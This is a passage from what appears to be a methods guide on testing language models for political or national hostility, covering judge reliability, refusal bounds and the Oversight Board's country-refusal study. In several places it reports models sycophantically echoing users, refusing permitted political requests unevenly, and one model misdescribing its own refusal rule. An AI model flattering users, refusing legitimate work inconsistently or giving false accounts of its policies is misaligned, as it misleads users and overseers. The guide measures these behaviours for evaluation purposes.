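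### Comparing hedges within a matched pair

An evaluator of hostility only needs to know whether a model hedges more when defending its own society, not exactly how much it hedges. If a judge is somewhat too strict with every essay, the error largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one essay's score from the other's.

Amayuelas and colleagues' five-point scale, on which a higher score means more hedging, is a reasonable starting point. Let *h* be this score. The hedging gap for a country is

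*H* = *h*(essay for pride) − *h*(essay against pride),

and, as with essay quality, the evaluator subtracts the French gap from the American one. Suppose the American essays score 4 for pride and 2 against it, and the French essays score 3 and 2. The gaps are 2 and 1, so the model adds one extra point of hedging to the defence of America.

The scale counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats together, although they affect a reader differently. Their effect could also be measured by calculating the share of each essay's words given to the other side's case, and by having a judge score the essay's stance before and after an editor removes the qualifying passages. If the essay in favour of pride moves from +1 to +2 and the essay against it stays at −2, the qualifying passages were weakening only the essay in favour.

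A gap in hedging may be partly justified, because a claim with weaker evidence deserves more caveats. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with invented countries and equally strong evidence for both sides.

### Asking for an opinion and arguing a case

If a model refuses many questions, rewording them until it answers can change the result, as Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. They tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, gun access and a wealth tax. In five-turn conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided.

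In the direct conversations, the user asked for the model's opinion and pressed harder each time. In the argued conversations, the user never asked for an opinion. Users with a view argued for it more and more forcefully, while the undecided user explored both sides. Another model, Qwen3.5, then labelled the final reply as agreement, disagreement, neutral or refusal.

Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of its direct conversations, compared with 8.8% for the next highest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the argued conversations, every model's refusal rate was 1% or less. Both kinds of conversation covered the same topics, so topic alone can't explain Llama's refusals. They depended mostly on the kind of request, but even in direct conversations Llama was inconsistent, refusing all three users on only 3 of the 38 topics.

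Part of the drop comes from the design. A user who never asks for a verdict gives the model less to refuse, and the judge had instructions to look for concessions in the argued conversations instead of explicit opinions. Even so, an evaluator who asks a model for its opinion of America but invites it to debate the merits of France could find a large gap in refusals that has nothing to do with either country.

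The models gave answers in the argued conversations, but many of those answers echoed the user. The researchers called a model sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with the claim when the user agreed and disagreed when the user disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick did this on 34.2% of topics in direct conversations and 94.7% in argued ones. It kept to one side on 21.1% of topics in direct conversations and 2.6% in argued ones. Across all 13 models, the median rate of sycophancy rose from 50.0% to 78.9%. This behavior isn't inevitable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 7.9% and Kimi K2 at 23.7% even in argued conversations.

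Continued pressure for an opinion has a similar effect. In a sample of the direct conversations, when the user had an opinion, the model's reply matched it 22% of the time on the first turn and 71% on the fifth. Early replies are therefore less influenced by the user, but more of them are evasive.

Testing with users on both sides helps to separate the model's stance from the echo. Let *s*(defender) be the model's average stance towards a country when the user defends it, and *s*(critic) the average when the user attacks it. Then

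viewpoint = [*s*(defender) + *s*(critic)] / 2

echo = [*s*(defender) − *s*(critic)] / 2.

If a model scores +1.2 with America's defenders and −1.6 with its critics, the viewpoint is −0.2 and the echo is 1.4. An evaluator who tested the model only with critics would have reported −1.6 and called it hostile.

The average removes the echo only if the model shifts equally toward both kinds of user. If it agrees more readily with critics, the viewpoint figure will be negative. The evaluator may want to detect this imbalance, provided that it isn't equally large with critics of France. The method also fails when the model agrees completely with everyone, because scores of +2 and −2 average to zero however the model would respond to a neutral user.

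### Checking the judge

Most of these codes will come from an LLM judge, so the evaluator has to check them against human codes. Li and colleagues had two team members code 100 replies independently, then resolve their differences to produce reference labels. The two coders agreed perfectly on whether each reply complied. The judge, GPT-5.5, matched the reference labels on that question 95% of the time.

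Several statistics describe this kind of agreement, and each has a weakness:

| Statistic | What it measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How often two coders choose the same label | High by chance when one label is very common |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | Can be unstable when a label is very rare |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with larger penalties for larger disagreements on a scale | Depends on how the penalties grow |
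| Fleiss' kappa | Agreement beyond chance among three or more coders | Doesn't show which coder differs |
| Correlation | Whether two coders' scores rise and fall together | Stays high if one coder is always a point harsher |

Li and colleagues' results show why a single accuracy figure is not enough to evaluate a judge. Their judge was 96.1% accurate at detecting whether a refusal came after an explanation and whether it included an offer to help with something else. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.917 for the offers and only 0.552 for the explanations.

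Using judges from several developers reduces the risk that one company's habits determine the result. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed on 93.9% of answers, with a kappa of 0.885. He was also testing both models, so he recalculated every result with each judge alone, and his main results held. A human coder scored 700 answers, but those scores correlated less strongly with the judges', at 0.74. Two models can agree with each other more than either agrees with a person, so a second judge doesn't replace human labels.

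Judges can differ most on the codes that matter here, such as "neutral". When Nogueira and colleagues had four models label the same 300 conversations, Grok 4.2 called 21% of them neutral, while the others called 10% to 13% neutral. Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the replies. Yadav and colleagues compared each of three judges with the majority vote of all three. GPT-4o matched the majority 97% of the time on replies from a Llama model but only 86% on replies from OLMo, another small model. Both figures overstate agreement, because each judge's own vote counted towards the majority.

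In *Framing the Narrative*, the judges didn't know which model had written a reply or under which condition, and the final score was the median of three scores. A test of hostility should also replace country names with placeholders where the text allows it, so that the judge's own treatment of America doesn't affect the scores.

Repeating the same judgement is a weak test of reliability. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine models, found that trivial changes altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts on average. But when the researchers falsely told the judges that independent reviewers disagreed, 69% of yes-or-no verdicts on refusal in political replies flipped, compared with 29% of verdicts on one set of harmful content. The researchers had chosen uncertain cases, and normal audits don't challenge the judge's verdicts. Still, the flips suggest that many of these verdicts were close calls.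 Among easily obtained predictors of a flip, initial disagreement among the judges was the best, so an evaluator with limited time should send the replies that judges disagree on to human coders.

Finally, the evaluator should calculate error rates separately for each country, because a high overall accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one of them. The filter that missed Llama's curved apostrophes was right about 94% of the time across the second dataset, but it caught all 33 refusals of American prompts and only 38 of the 58 refusals of North Korean ones. It therefore missed most of the difference in refusals between the two groups. In the first dataset, all four of the filter's false alarms were also on North Korean prompts.

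With error rates for each side, the evaluator can correct the totals. If *q* is the share of replies that the judge labels as refusals, *t* the share of real refusals it catches and *e* the share of other replies it wrongly labels as refusals, the estimated true refusal rate is

(*q* − *e*) / (*t* − *e*).

For the North Korean prompts, *q* was 38/60, *t* was 38/58 and *e* was 0, which gives the correct rate of 97%. In practice, *t* and *e* have to be estimated from a human-labelled sample. If the judge catches about 85% of refusals, the evaluator needs roughly 50 real refusals per country to estimate *t* to within 10 percentage points. The sample also needs to include replies that the judge did not label as refusals, because checking only the flagged ones would have missed the 20 refusals with the wrong apostrophe.

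## Estimating a viewpoint when the model often declines to answer

Refusals have no stance to score. If an evaluator leaves them out of the average, the result describes only the requests that the model answered, and those may differ from the ones it refused.

### Selection into answering

Suppose a model that answered every question would criticise the United States on 50 of 100 questions and France on 50 of 100 matching questions. In practice, it answers every question about the United States but refuses 30 of the French questions on which it would have been critical. Only 20 of its 70 remaining answers about France are critical, or 29%, compared with 50% for the United States. The model looks more hostile to the United States, although its views of the two countries are the same.

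This distortion, called selection into answering, arises when the answers available to score are not a random sample of those the model might have given. It can hide hostility as easily as it can create the appearance of it.

Economists face the same problem with wages. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) studied Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. An earlier evaluation had randomly divided applicants into a group that could enrol and a control group that could not, so the two were comparable at the start. But wages are observed only for people with jobs, and the programme changed who had one. Comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups therefore meant comparing different kinds of people, despite the random assignment. Matched pairs have the same weakness, because even when the requests are comparable, changing the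 country can change which of them the model answers.

Researchers often handle refusals by assuming that answers are missing at random, meaning that whether the model answers is unrelated to what it would have said. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. It is especially doubtful for political questions, because a model may refuse when its likely answer would offend someone.

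### Three quantities to report

An evaluator can avoid that assumption by reporting three quantities instead of one:

- The gap in answering is the share of requests that the model answers about its own society, minus the share it answers about the comparator.
- The gap in stance among answers is the difference between the two average scores, using only the replies that have a score.
- The bounds on the full gap are the lowest and highest values that the gap in stance could take if the model had answered everything.

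To calculate the bounds, let *p* be the share of requests that the model answers, *m* the mean score of those answers, and *L* and *U* the lowest and highest scores on the scale. The missing answers must average somewhere between *L* and *U*, so the full mean lies between

*pm* + (1 − *p*)*L* and *pm* + (1 − *p*)*U*.

The distance between these limits is (1 − *p*)(*U* − *L*). It grows in proportion to the share of missing answers and falls to zero when none are missing, as *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) also shows. To find the lowest possible gap, the evaluator subtracts the comparator's highest possible mean from the own society's lowest. To find the highest possible gap, the evaluator subtracts the comparator's lowest possible mean from the own society's highest.

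*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician Cochran used worst-case bounds like these for surveys with missing data in 1953, but abandoned them because they were so conservative. The textbook adds that such bounds on a difference often include zero and so have little practical interest. Manski, who revived the method, replies that a wide range is an honest account of what the data can support, unlike a precise number that rests on a doubtful assumption.

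Another objection applies to language models in particular. There may be no answer behind a refusal, so the "full mean" may describe something that doesn't exist. The gap in answering should therefore be reported as a separate finding as well as used to calculate the bounds.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator scores replies from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most favourable to the country. The evaluator sends 200 requests about the model's own society and 200 about a comparator. The model answers 180 of the requests about its own society; 60 of those answers score 3, 60 score 5 and 60 score 7. It answers 100 of the requests about the comparator, with a mean score of 5.6.

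| | Own society | Comparator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 90% | 50% | +40 points |
| Mean among answers | 5.0 | 5.6 | −0.6 |
| Mean with refusals scored at 5 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −0.3 |
| Lowest possible full mean | 4.5 | 2.8 | −3.3 |
| Highest possible full mean | 5.5 | 7.8 | +2.7 |

The answers alone suggest mild hostility, with a gap of −0.6. Scoring each refusal at 5 halves the gap, because half of the comparator's scores are then 5 by definition.

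For the worst case, the 180 answers about the own society contribute 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.5 to the full mean. The 20 missing answers add nothing if they would all have scored 0, and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if they would all have scored 10. The comparator's answers contribute 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.8, and the missing half adds between 0 and 5. The lowest possible gap is therefore 4.5 − 7.8 = −3.3, and the highest is 5.5 − 2.8 = +2.7. (The last two rows of the table show these limits in the final column. They are not differences between the two figures beside them.)

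### Trimming the extra answers

Lee obtained narrower bounds by making one assumption about which data are missing. Here, the assumption is that if the model answers a request about the comparator, it would also answer the same request about its own society.

If so, the 100 comparator answers all belong to requests that the model answers either way. Another 100 of the 180 answers about the own society belong to the same group, and the other 80 are extra. The share of extra answers is

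(0.9 − 0.5) / 0.9 = 44%.

The evaluator can't tell which 80 are extra, but can calculate the two extremes. If they are the 80 most favourable, the remaining 100 are 60 threes and 40 fives, with a mean of 3.8. If they are the 80 least favourable, the remaining 100 are 60 sevens and 40 fives, with a mean of 6.2. Subtracting 5.6 from each mean puts the gap between −1.8 and +0.6. This range describes only the half of the 200 requests that the model would answer about both countries.

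The width of Lee's bounds depends mainly on the difference between the two answer rates, while that of the worst-case bounds depends on how much data is missing in total. In the Job Corps data, wages were missing for about 54% of people 90 weeks after assignment, yet Lee estimated that the programme raised wages by between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, the worst-case bounds ran from −75% to +80%. If a model refused half of the requests about each country, Lee's bounds would similarly be narrow and the worst-case bounds wide.

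The one-direction assumption may be wrong, however. A model might have a rule against discussing American elections but not French ones, yet refuse other French topics more often than their American equivalents. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) says the assumption can be too strong in practice, and describes a version that lets the direction differ between groups of cases. An evaluator could use this version to trim separately for each topic. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) notes that trimming within groups can also tighten the bounds.

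A method that Lee credits to Zhang and Rubin sometimes makes the assumption unnecessary. In the example, the model left only 20 requests about its own society unanswered, so at most 20 of the 100 comparator answers can belong to requests that it would answer only about the comparator. At least 80 requests would therefore get an answer either way. If the comparator's answers were 70 fives and 30 sevens, trimming both sides to 80 answers would put the gap between −2.25 and +1.25. The method fails if the two answer rates add up to 100% or less, because there may then be no requests that the model would answer either way.

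With matched pairs, an evaluator can often check the overlap directly, since each pair shows whether the model answered both versions. Abboud and colleagues use this information when they compute scores for pairs without a refusal. The evaluator can also count the pairs in which the model answered only the comparator's version, a pattern that Lee's assumption rules out. Because replies are partly random, it helps to send each version several times.

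Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends showing how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds. For the example, that gives:

| Assumption about the missing answers | Gap in stance |
|---|---|
| They lie somewhere on the scale | −3.3 to +2.7 |
| They would all score between 2 and 8 | −2.1 to +1.5 |
| Naming the own society only adds answers | −1.8 to +0.6, for requests answered either way |
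| Each counts as a 5 | −0.3 |
| They resemble the answers given | −0.6 |

The data neither establish hostility nor rule it out. Every range includes zero, and the two single figures depend on the assumptions that are hardest to defend. The one firm result is that the model answers questions about its own society far more often than questions about others, which alone doesn't show whether its answers favor that society.

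The same method can give a clear result when the model refuses less often. If the model answered 95% of the requests in each set, with means of 4.0 and 5.6, the worst-case bounds on the difference would run from −2.0 to −1.0. Apart from sampling error, the evaluator could then conclude that the model was harsher on its own society in these requests.

### An experiment that counts refusals

In an experiment published in September 2026, Timoneda treated refusal as an outcome instead of discarding it. He tested six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The five topics were abortion and Catalan independence, which are contested; climate change and Nazism, which have settled answers; and pineapple on pizza, a control with nothing at stake. He registered the design publicly before collecting the data.

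Each conversation began with seven scripted messages in which the user revealed a randomly assigned identity. For abortion, the five identities ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a further condition, the user asked the question without revealing anything. The study ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and identity, for a total of 7,500 conversations and 22,500 replies to the main questions.

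Timoneda describes the results in terms of "speech regimes". A speech regime is a system's policy on whether to answer, what position to take and what to convey when it takes none, given the topic and what it has learned about the user. There are five types:

| Regime | Whom the system answers | Does its position depend on the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Engager | Most users | Yes |
| Fixed position | Most users | No |
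| Selective abstainer | Some users, depending on their views | It may or may not |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes |
| Abstainer | Few users or none | No |

On abortion, the six systems fell into four of these types. Each system's answers were scored from 0 ("illegal in all cases") to 10 ("legal in all cases"). The slope in the next table is the change in a system's score with each step from the most conservative user towards the most liberal. A positive slope means the system moved towards the user's view.

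| System | Refused | Slope among answers | Worst-case bounds on the slope | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 0.79 | 0.32 to 1.08 | Engager |
| Claude | 92% | 0.30 | −2.55 to 2.59 | Selective abstainer |
| Grok | 85% | 0.73 | −2.27 to 2.56 | Conditional engager |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 1.53 | −2.04 to 2.76 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral | 78% | 0.43 | −2.17 to 2.57 | Conditional engager |
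| Gemma | 100% | none | −3.00 to 3.00 | Abstainer |

To get the lower bound, Timoneda scored every refusal in the way that would weaken the slope most, counting refusals to liberal users as opposition to abortion and refusals to conservative users as support. GPT refused so rarely that its slope stayed positive. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative users. Claude's slope is based on 65 answers, and the refusals could reverse it.

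The clearest result for Claude is that it took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and only 3% of its replies to everyone else. The difference might come from the users' politics or from the particular claims in their script. The strongly conservative user demanded an abortion ban with "no exceptions", and Claude's replies to that demand all argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Because each identity had only one script, the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's ideology from the effect of the script's claims.

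Timoneda also calculated Lee bounds, which were not part of the registered plan. These bound the full difference between the scores for strongly liberal and strongly conservative users, while the bounds in the table are for the change per step. They describe only the conversations that would get an answer under either identity. On abortion, the bounds were 3.53 to 3.66 points for GPT, 7.77 to 8.39 for DeepSeek, 3.32 to 4.61 for Grok and 1.15 to 2.19 for Mistral. For Claude they were −0.43 to 4.57, which still includes zero.

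These narrower bounds support the claim that DeepSeek and Grok adapt to the user, but only if the one-direction assumption holds. The bounds also have sampling error. For Mistral, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.02, so the interval barely excludes zero.

Statistical significance does not rule out selection bias, as another result from Claude shows. On Catalan independence, Claude's slope of 0.51 was significant at the 5% level, but only ten of its 750 replies gave an answer, and the worst-case bounds on the slope ran from −2.94 to 2.96.

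### Positions that a refusal doesn't hide

A model can express views in a conversation even when it refuses to answer the direct question. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies to the user's opening statements about abortion. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, although it then refused most of the direct questions.

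Views can also emerge on a related topic. After the abortion questions, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers clearly shifted towards the position on guns that the user's views on abortion would suggest. When it took a position, it gave a one-word "Yes" 35% of the time to strongly anti-abortion users and never to users who supported abortion rights. This result is weaker than those percentages suggest, because the two LLM judges scored one-word answers differently and the slope was not significant under Claude's scores alone.

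If a model declines to judge a country, a test of hostility could score how it responds to a user's praise or criticism of that country earlier in the conversation. The evaluator would need to separate the model's agreement with the user from its own lean.

### How the midpoint makes silence look moderate

Many evaluators give refusals the middle score. On a scale from 0 to 10, this changes the average to

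*pm* + (1 − *p*)5 = 5 + *p*(*m* − 5).

Scoring refusals at the midpoint, 5, shrinks the average's distance from the centre in proportion to the share of replies that take a position. Grok took a position in about 14% of its replies to strongly conservative users on abortion, and those answers averaged 0.07, close to the score for a total ban. With refusals included, the average is about 4.3, which looks moderate.

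Averaging over users hides even more of the difference between models. If refusals are scored at the midpoint of 5, a model that never answers, a model that always endorses a compromise, and a model that gives liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1 would all average 5. Scoring refusals at 5 also hides how much answers vary with the user. When Timoneda does this, the slope for DeepSeek's abortion answers falls from 1.53 to 0.36, and Claude's falls from 0.30 to 0.02.

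The same rule can also exaggerate a difference. On climate change, Gemma's answers were usually close to the scientific consensus, but it refused about half of the questions from sceptical users. Scoring those refusals at 5 put them well below its answers, which raised its slope from 0.20 to 0.69. In a test of hostility, a model that praised two countries whenever it answered would appear more hostile to the one it refused to discuss more often.

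*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used a voter questionnaire to compare 66 models with 184 Swiss members of parliament, and found that the models were centre-left. The study replaced unreadable answers with the neutral midpoint, and each replacement pulls a model towards the centre. Barmettler had already excluded models that failed a refusal and completeness check, which should limit the effect.

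A reader may well find a balanced answer neutral, so a midpoint score can fairly describe what users see. That score isn't evidence of which side the model's answers would support if they weren't balanced.

### Can the systems take a side at all?

The pizza control tests whether models refuse political questions because they can't express preferences in general. Every system that refused most abortion questions sided with the user on pineapple pizza at least some of the time. The slopes ranged from 1.72 points per step between the three user identities for Mistral to 4.34 for Grok. Even Claude averaged 8.2 for users who liked pineapple and 4.5 for those who didn't.

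Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy that depends on the topic. Most of the data fit this conclusion, but Mistral is a partial exception because only 52 of its 150 first replies to users with a pizza script counted as positions. The pizza control also can't show whether a developer planned the restraint or it emerged in training.

Two of the topics, Nazism and climate change, have accepted answers. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, most held to the scientific consensus for every user, but Grok's average score fell from 9.64 when no user identity was given to 6.78 for strongly sceptical users.

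The experiment compares users rather than countries, so it contains no direct evidence of hostility to America. But an evaluator could easily adapt its control by asking about American and French breakfasts as well as the two countries' wars. If the model gives opinions on both countries' breakfasts but declines to give them on one country's wars, the refusals are related to the political topic and aren't a general reluctance to discuss that country.

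### From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

Timoneda had used the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, so those results could be compared with the July results for Grok 4.3. Each set had 250 conversations, and GPT-5.5 alone scored both.

| User | Grok 3: share answered | Grok 3: mean stance | Grok 4.3: share answered | Grok 4.3: mean stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
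| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

The overall average fell only slightly, from 5.10 to 4.72, when refusals were scored at 5, but excluding refusals it fell from 5.74 to 3.58. Grok 3 shifted towards both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 no longer shifted towards strongly liberal users and answered conservatives much more often.

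Selection could explain some of this, and the pattern of answers makes it hard to correct for. When strongly liberal users first asked the question, Grok 3 answered 4% of the time and Grok 4.3 answered 34%. After the second request for a direct answer, Grok 3 answered 56% of the time and Grok 4.3 answered 30%. Because the newer version answered more often at first but less often after the second request, Lee's assumption that the difference in answering runs in only one direction fails for the three turns together.

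Within a single turn, Grok 3 may answer every conversation that Grok 4.3 answers. After the second request, Grok 3 gave 28 answers with a mean of 9.18, and Grok 4.3 gave 15 with a mean of 3.93. If so, the drop is smallest when Grok 3's 13 extra answers all scored 10. Its other 15 would still average 8.47, so the drop is at least 4.5 points for conversations that both versions would answer. This is strong evidence that the content of the answers changed, and not only which conversations were answered.

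The cause is less clear. The shift matches Elon Musk's public statements about Grok, but we can't tell from the outputs whether xAI intended it. The February data also came from an archive, not the registered experiment. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so evaluators of hostility have reason to save every transcript and repeat the test with each release.

### Designs that narrow the bounds

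The most reliable way to narrow the bounds is to get more answers. DeepSeek refused 76% of the time on abortion but only 35% on Catalan independence, where its worst-case bounds of 0.69 to 2.44 exclude zero. Evaluators can get more answers by choosing less sensitive tasks, such as comparing two countries' public transport or summarising their constitutions. But a fair summary of a constitution doesn't show how the model would judge a more sensitive subject, such as a war.

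Pressing for an answer also gets more responses. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek answered 19% of the initial questions and at least 95% after each request to be direct. But pressure can change the content of the answers as well as their frequency, so the evaluator should press equally hard about both countries and report the results of each turn separately.

Asking the model to argue a case rather than give its opinion reduces refusals further. Refusals nearly disappeared in Nogueira and colleagues' argued conversations, but many models echoed the user. Assigning the model a side also avoids most of the missing-data problem, but the test then measures even-handedness rather than the model's own position.

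Recording why an answer is missing can also help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV surveys in Malawi, narrowed its bounds by separating people whose results were missing for reasons unrelated to infection, such as careless data collection, from other non-responders. Suppose that 40 of the comparator's 100 missing answers in the worked example came from a server failure unrelated to their content. Dropping those requests raises the comparator's answer rate to 62.5% and narrows the bounds on the gap from −3.3 and +2.7 to −2.75 and +2.0. Refusals that cite a developer's rule can't be dropped this way, because the model may apply the rule more often when its answer would be harsh.

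More prompts reduce the sampling error around each end of the bounds, but they don't bring the ends closer together. As Manski points out, a larger sample has more missing data as well as more observations. With 2,000 requests per country and the same answer rates and means, the worst-case range in the example would still be −3.3 to +2.7.

### How many prompts to use

A test can contain much less evidence than its number of replies suggests. Timoneda scored three replies from each conversation. Because replies from the same conversation resemble each other, he recalculated the uncertainty by treating each conversation as a cluster. Most margins of error on the slopes grew, but his main results held. The correction doesn't account for the wording that conversations shared, though, since each system's 1,250 conversations came from 25 scripts, each repeated 50 times.

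Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this kind of repetition with school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

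The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*,

where *k* is the number of variants of each question and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 questions in ten wordings each and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 200 requests contain about as much information as 54 independent ones.

The value of *ρ* has to come from a pilot because it varies widely. Qiu found about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. With very few sources, the test data can't provide a reliable estimate of *ρ*. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends planning the sample around independent prompt conditions instead of the raw number of responses.

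For a rough plan, suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a point, and the difference within a matched pair has a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator then needs about 125 independent pairs in which the model answers both sides. If each question has five wordings and *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, which raises the requirement to about 275 answered pairs from 55 questions. If the model refuses at least one side of every pair for half of the questions, the evaluator has to write about 110 questions.

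*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) warns against using the standard formula for confidence intervals on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, even when the items are independent. With enough different questions, an evaluator can instead resample whole questions many times, keeping every wording and both countries' versions of each question together, and recalculate the gap in answering, the gap in stance and the bounds each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in each gap and in each end of the bounds.

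## Comparing how models treat different countries and governments

News coverage can make a difference in refusals look like a difference in opinion. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) mainly measured which requests for criticism the models refused. Euronews covered the study in *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026), and people who shared a link to that article on 16 July 2026 passed on the headline "AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds". Readers who already suspected that models are hostile to the West could take that headline as confirmation.

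*The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) and *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) instead presented the same study as a story about censorship. Both accounts fit the numbers, since a model that refuses to attack one leader and agrees to attack another produces more criticism of the second. But "more critical" also suggests a lower opinion of the second leader, which is a separate question. "Western" is imprecise too, because the freer places in the study included Chile, Japan and Taiwan alongside Britain and the United States.

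### Seven requests about ten jurisdictions

The Oversight Board rules on disputed content decisions at Meta, which funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 it sent seven kinds of request, all in English, to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether an authority had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument that violence against the authority was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

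The authorities came from ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the permissive group, either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In each jurisdiction, the requests covered an office, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. With five repetitions, there were 14,000 requests, which yielded 13,524 responses because of technical failures.

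The definition of refusal was broad. It included flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral, replies to yes-or-no questions that gave both sides about equal space and chose neither, and even the reply that violence can never be justified. An automatic classifier applied these rules and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 390 test responses.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. For opinions, the refusal rate was 41% in both groups, and for material about violence it was above 90% in both. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board found that the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.1. The odds were clearly higher for restrictive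 jurisdictions, but how much higher is uncertain, probably because the sample included only ten jurisdictions.

### Some models made no distinction

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Oversight Board gives in its text:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
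| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The model labelled Claude Sonnet 4 was actually Sonnet 4.5. The two Chinese models have much the same gap as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama, so the developer's country doesn't explain the pattern. The company doesn't explain it either, because Google built both Gemini models and only one of them has a gap.

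Refusal rates could vary widely between named leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. It refused four of five against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. One of those refusals included the claim that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which the Trump flyers contradict.

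### The Taiwan exception

Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Averaged over the ten models, the Oversight Board's figures give a refusal rate of about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5%, respectively.

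For several other models, the table that breaks down these rates doesn't match the text. In the table, Gemini 3 Flash refuses 25% of requests about Taiwan, but according to the text it refused no critical material. The labels of the six middle rows are probably in the wrong order. If they are put in alphabetical order and the numbers stay where they are, the rows match the overall rates in the text for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, both Gemini models and GPT-5.2. If that order is right, DeepSeek-V3 refused 25% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 2.6% for the other permissive places. The averages above don't depend on the labels.

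### What the models answered when they did answer

The models' answers to the yes-or-no questions show no sign of a lower opinion of Western governments. When asked whether the authorities had done a good job, the models showed no significant difference between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. When asked whether the user should support the authorities, they were significantly more likely to answer yes for permissive jurisdictions. Llama 4 Maverick recommended supporting the authorities in the United States, Britain, Chile and Taiwan, often calling it a civic duty. It never recommended supporting those in a restrictive jurisdiction, and nearly always cited human rights as the reason.

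The protest question seems to show the opposite, since the answer that there were no good reasons to protest was more common for restrictive jurisdictions. The Board coded that answer as favourable to the government. But 133 of the 232 such answers about restrictive jurisdictions mentioned "risk", compared with 18 of 145 about permissive ones. Excluding these leaves 99 answers for the restrictive group and 127 for the permissive group. Many of the apparently favourable answers were warnings that protesting is dangerous, which don't express approval of the government.

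Llama and Grok account for most of the gap on support, while the Anthropic and OpenAI models refused so often that they contributed little. With 41% of opinions missing, worst-case bounds on the full gap would be very wide.

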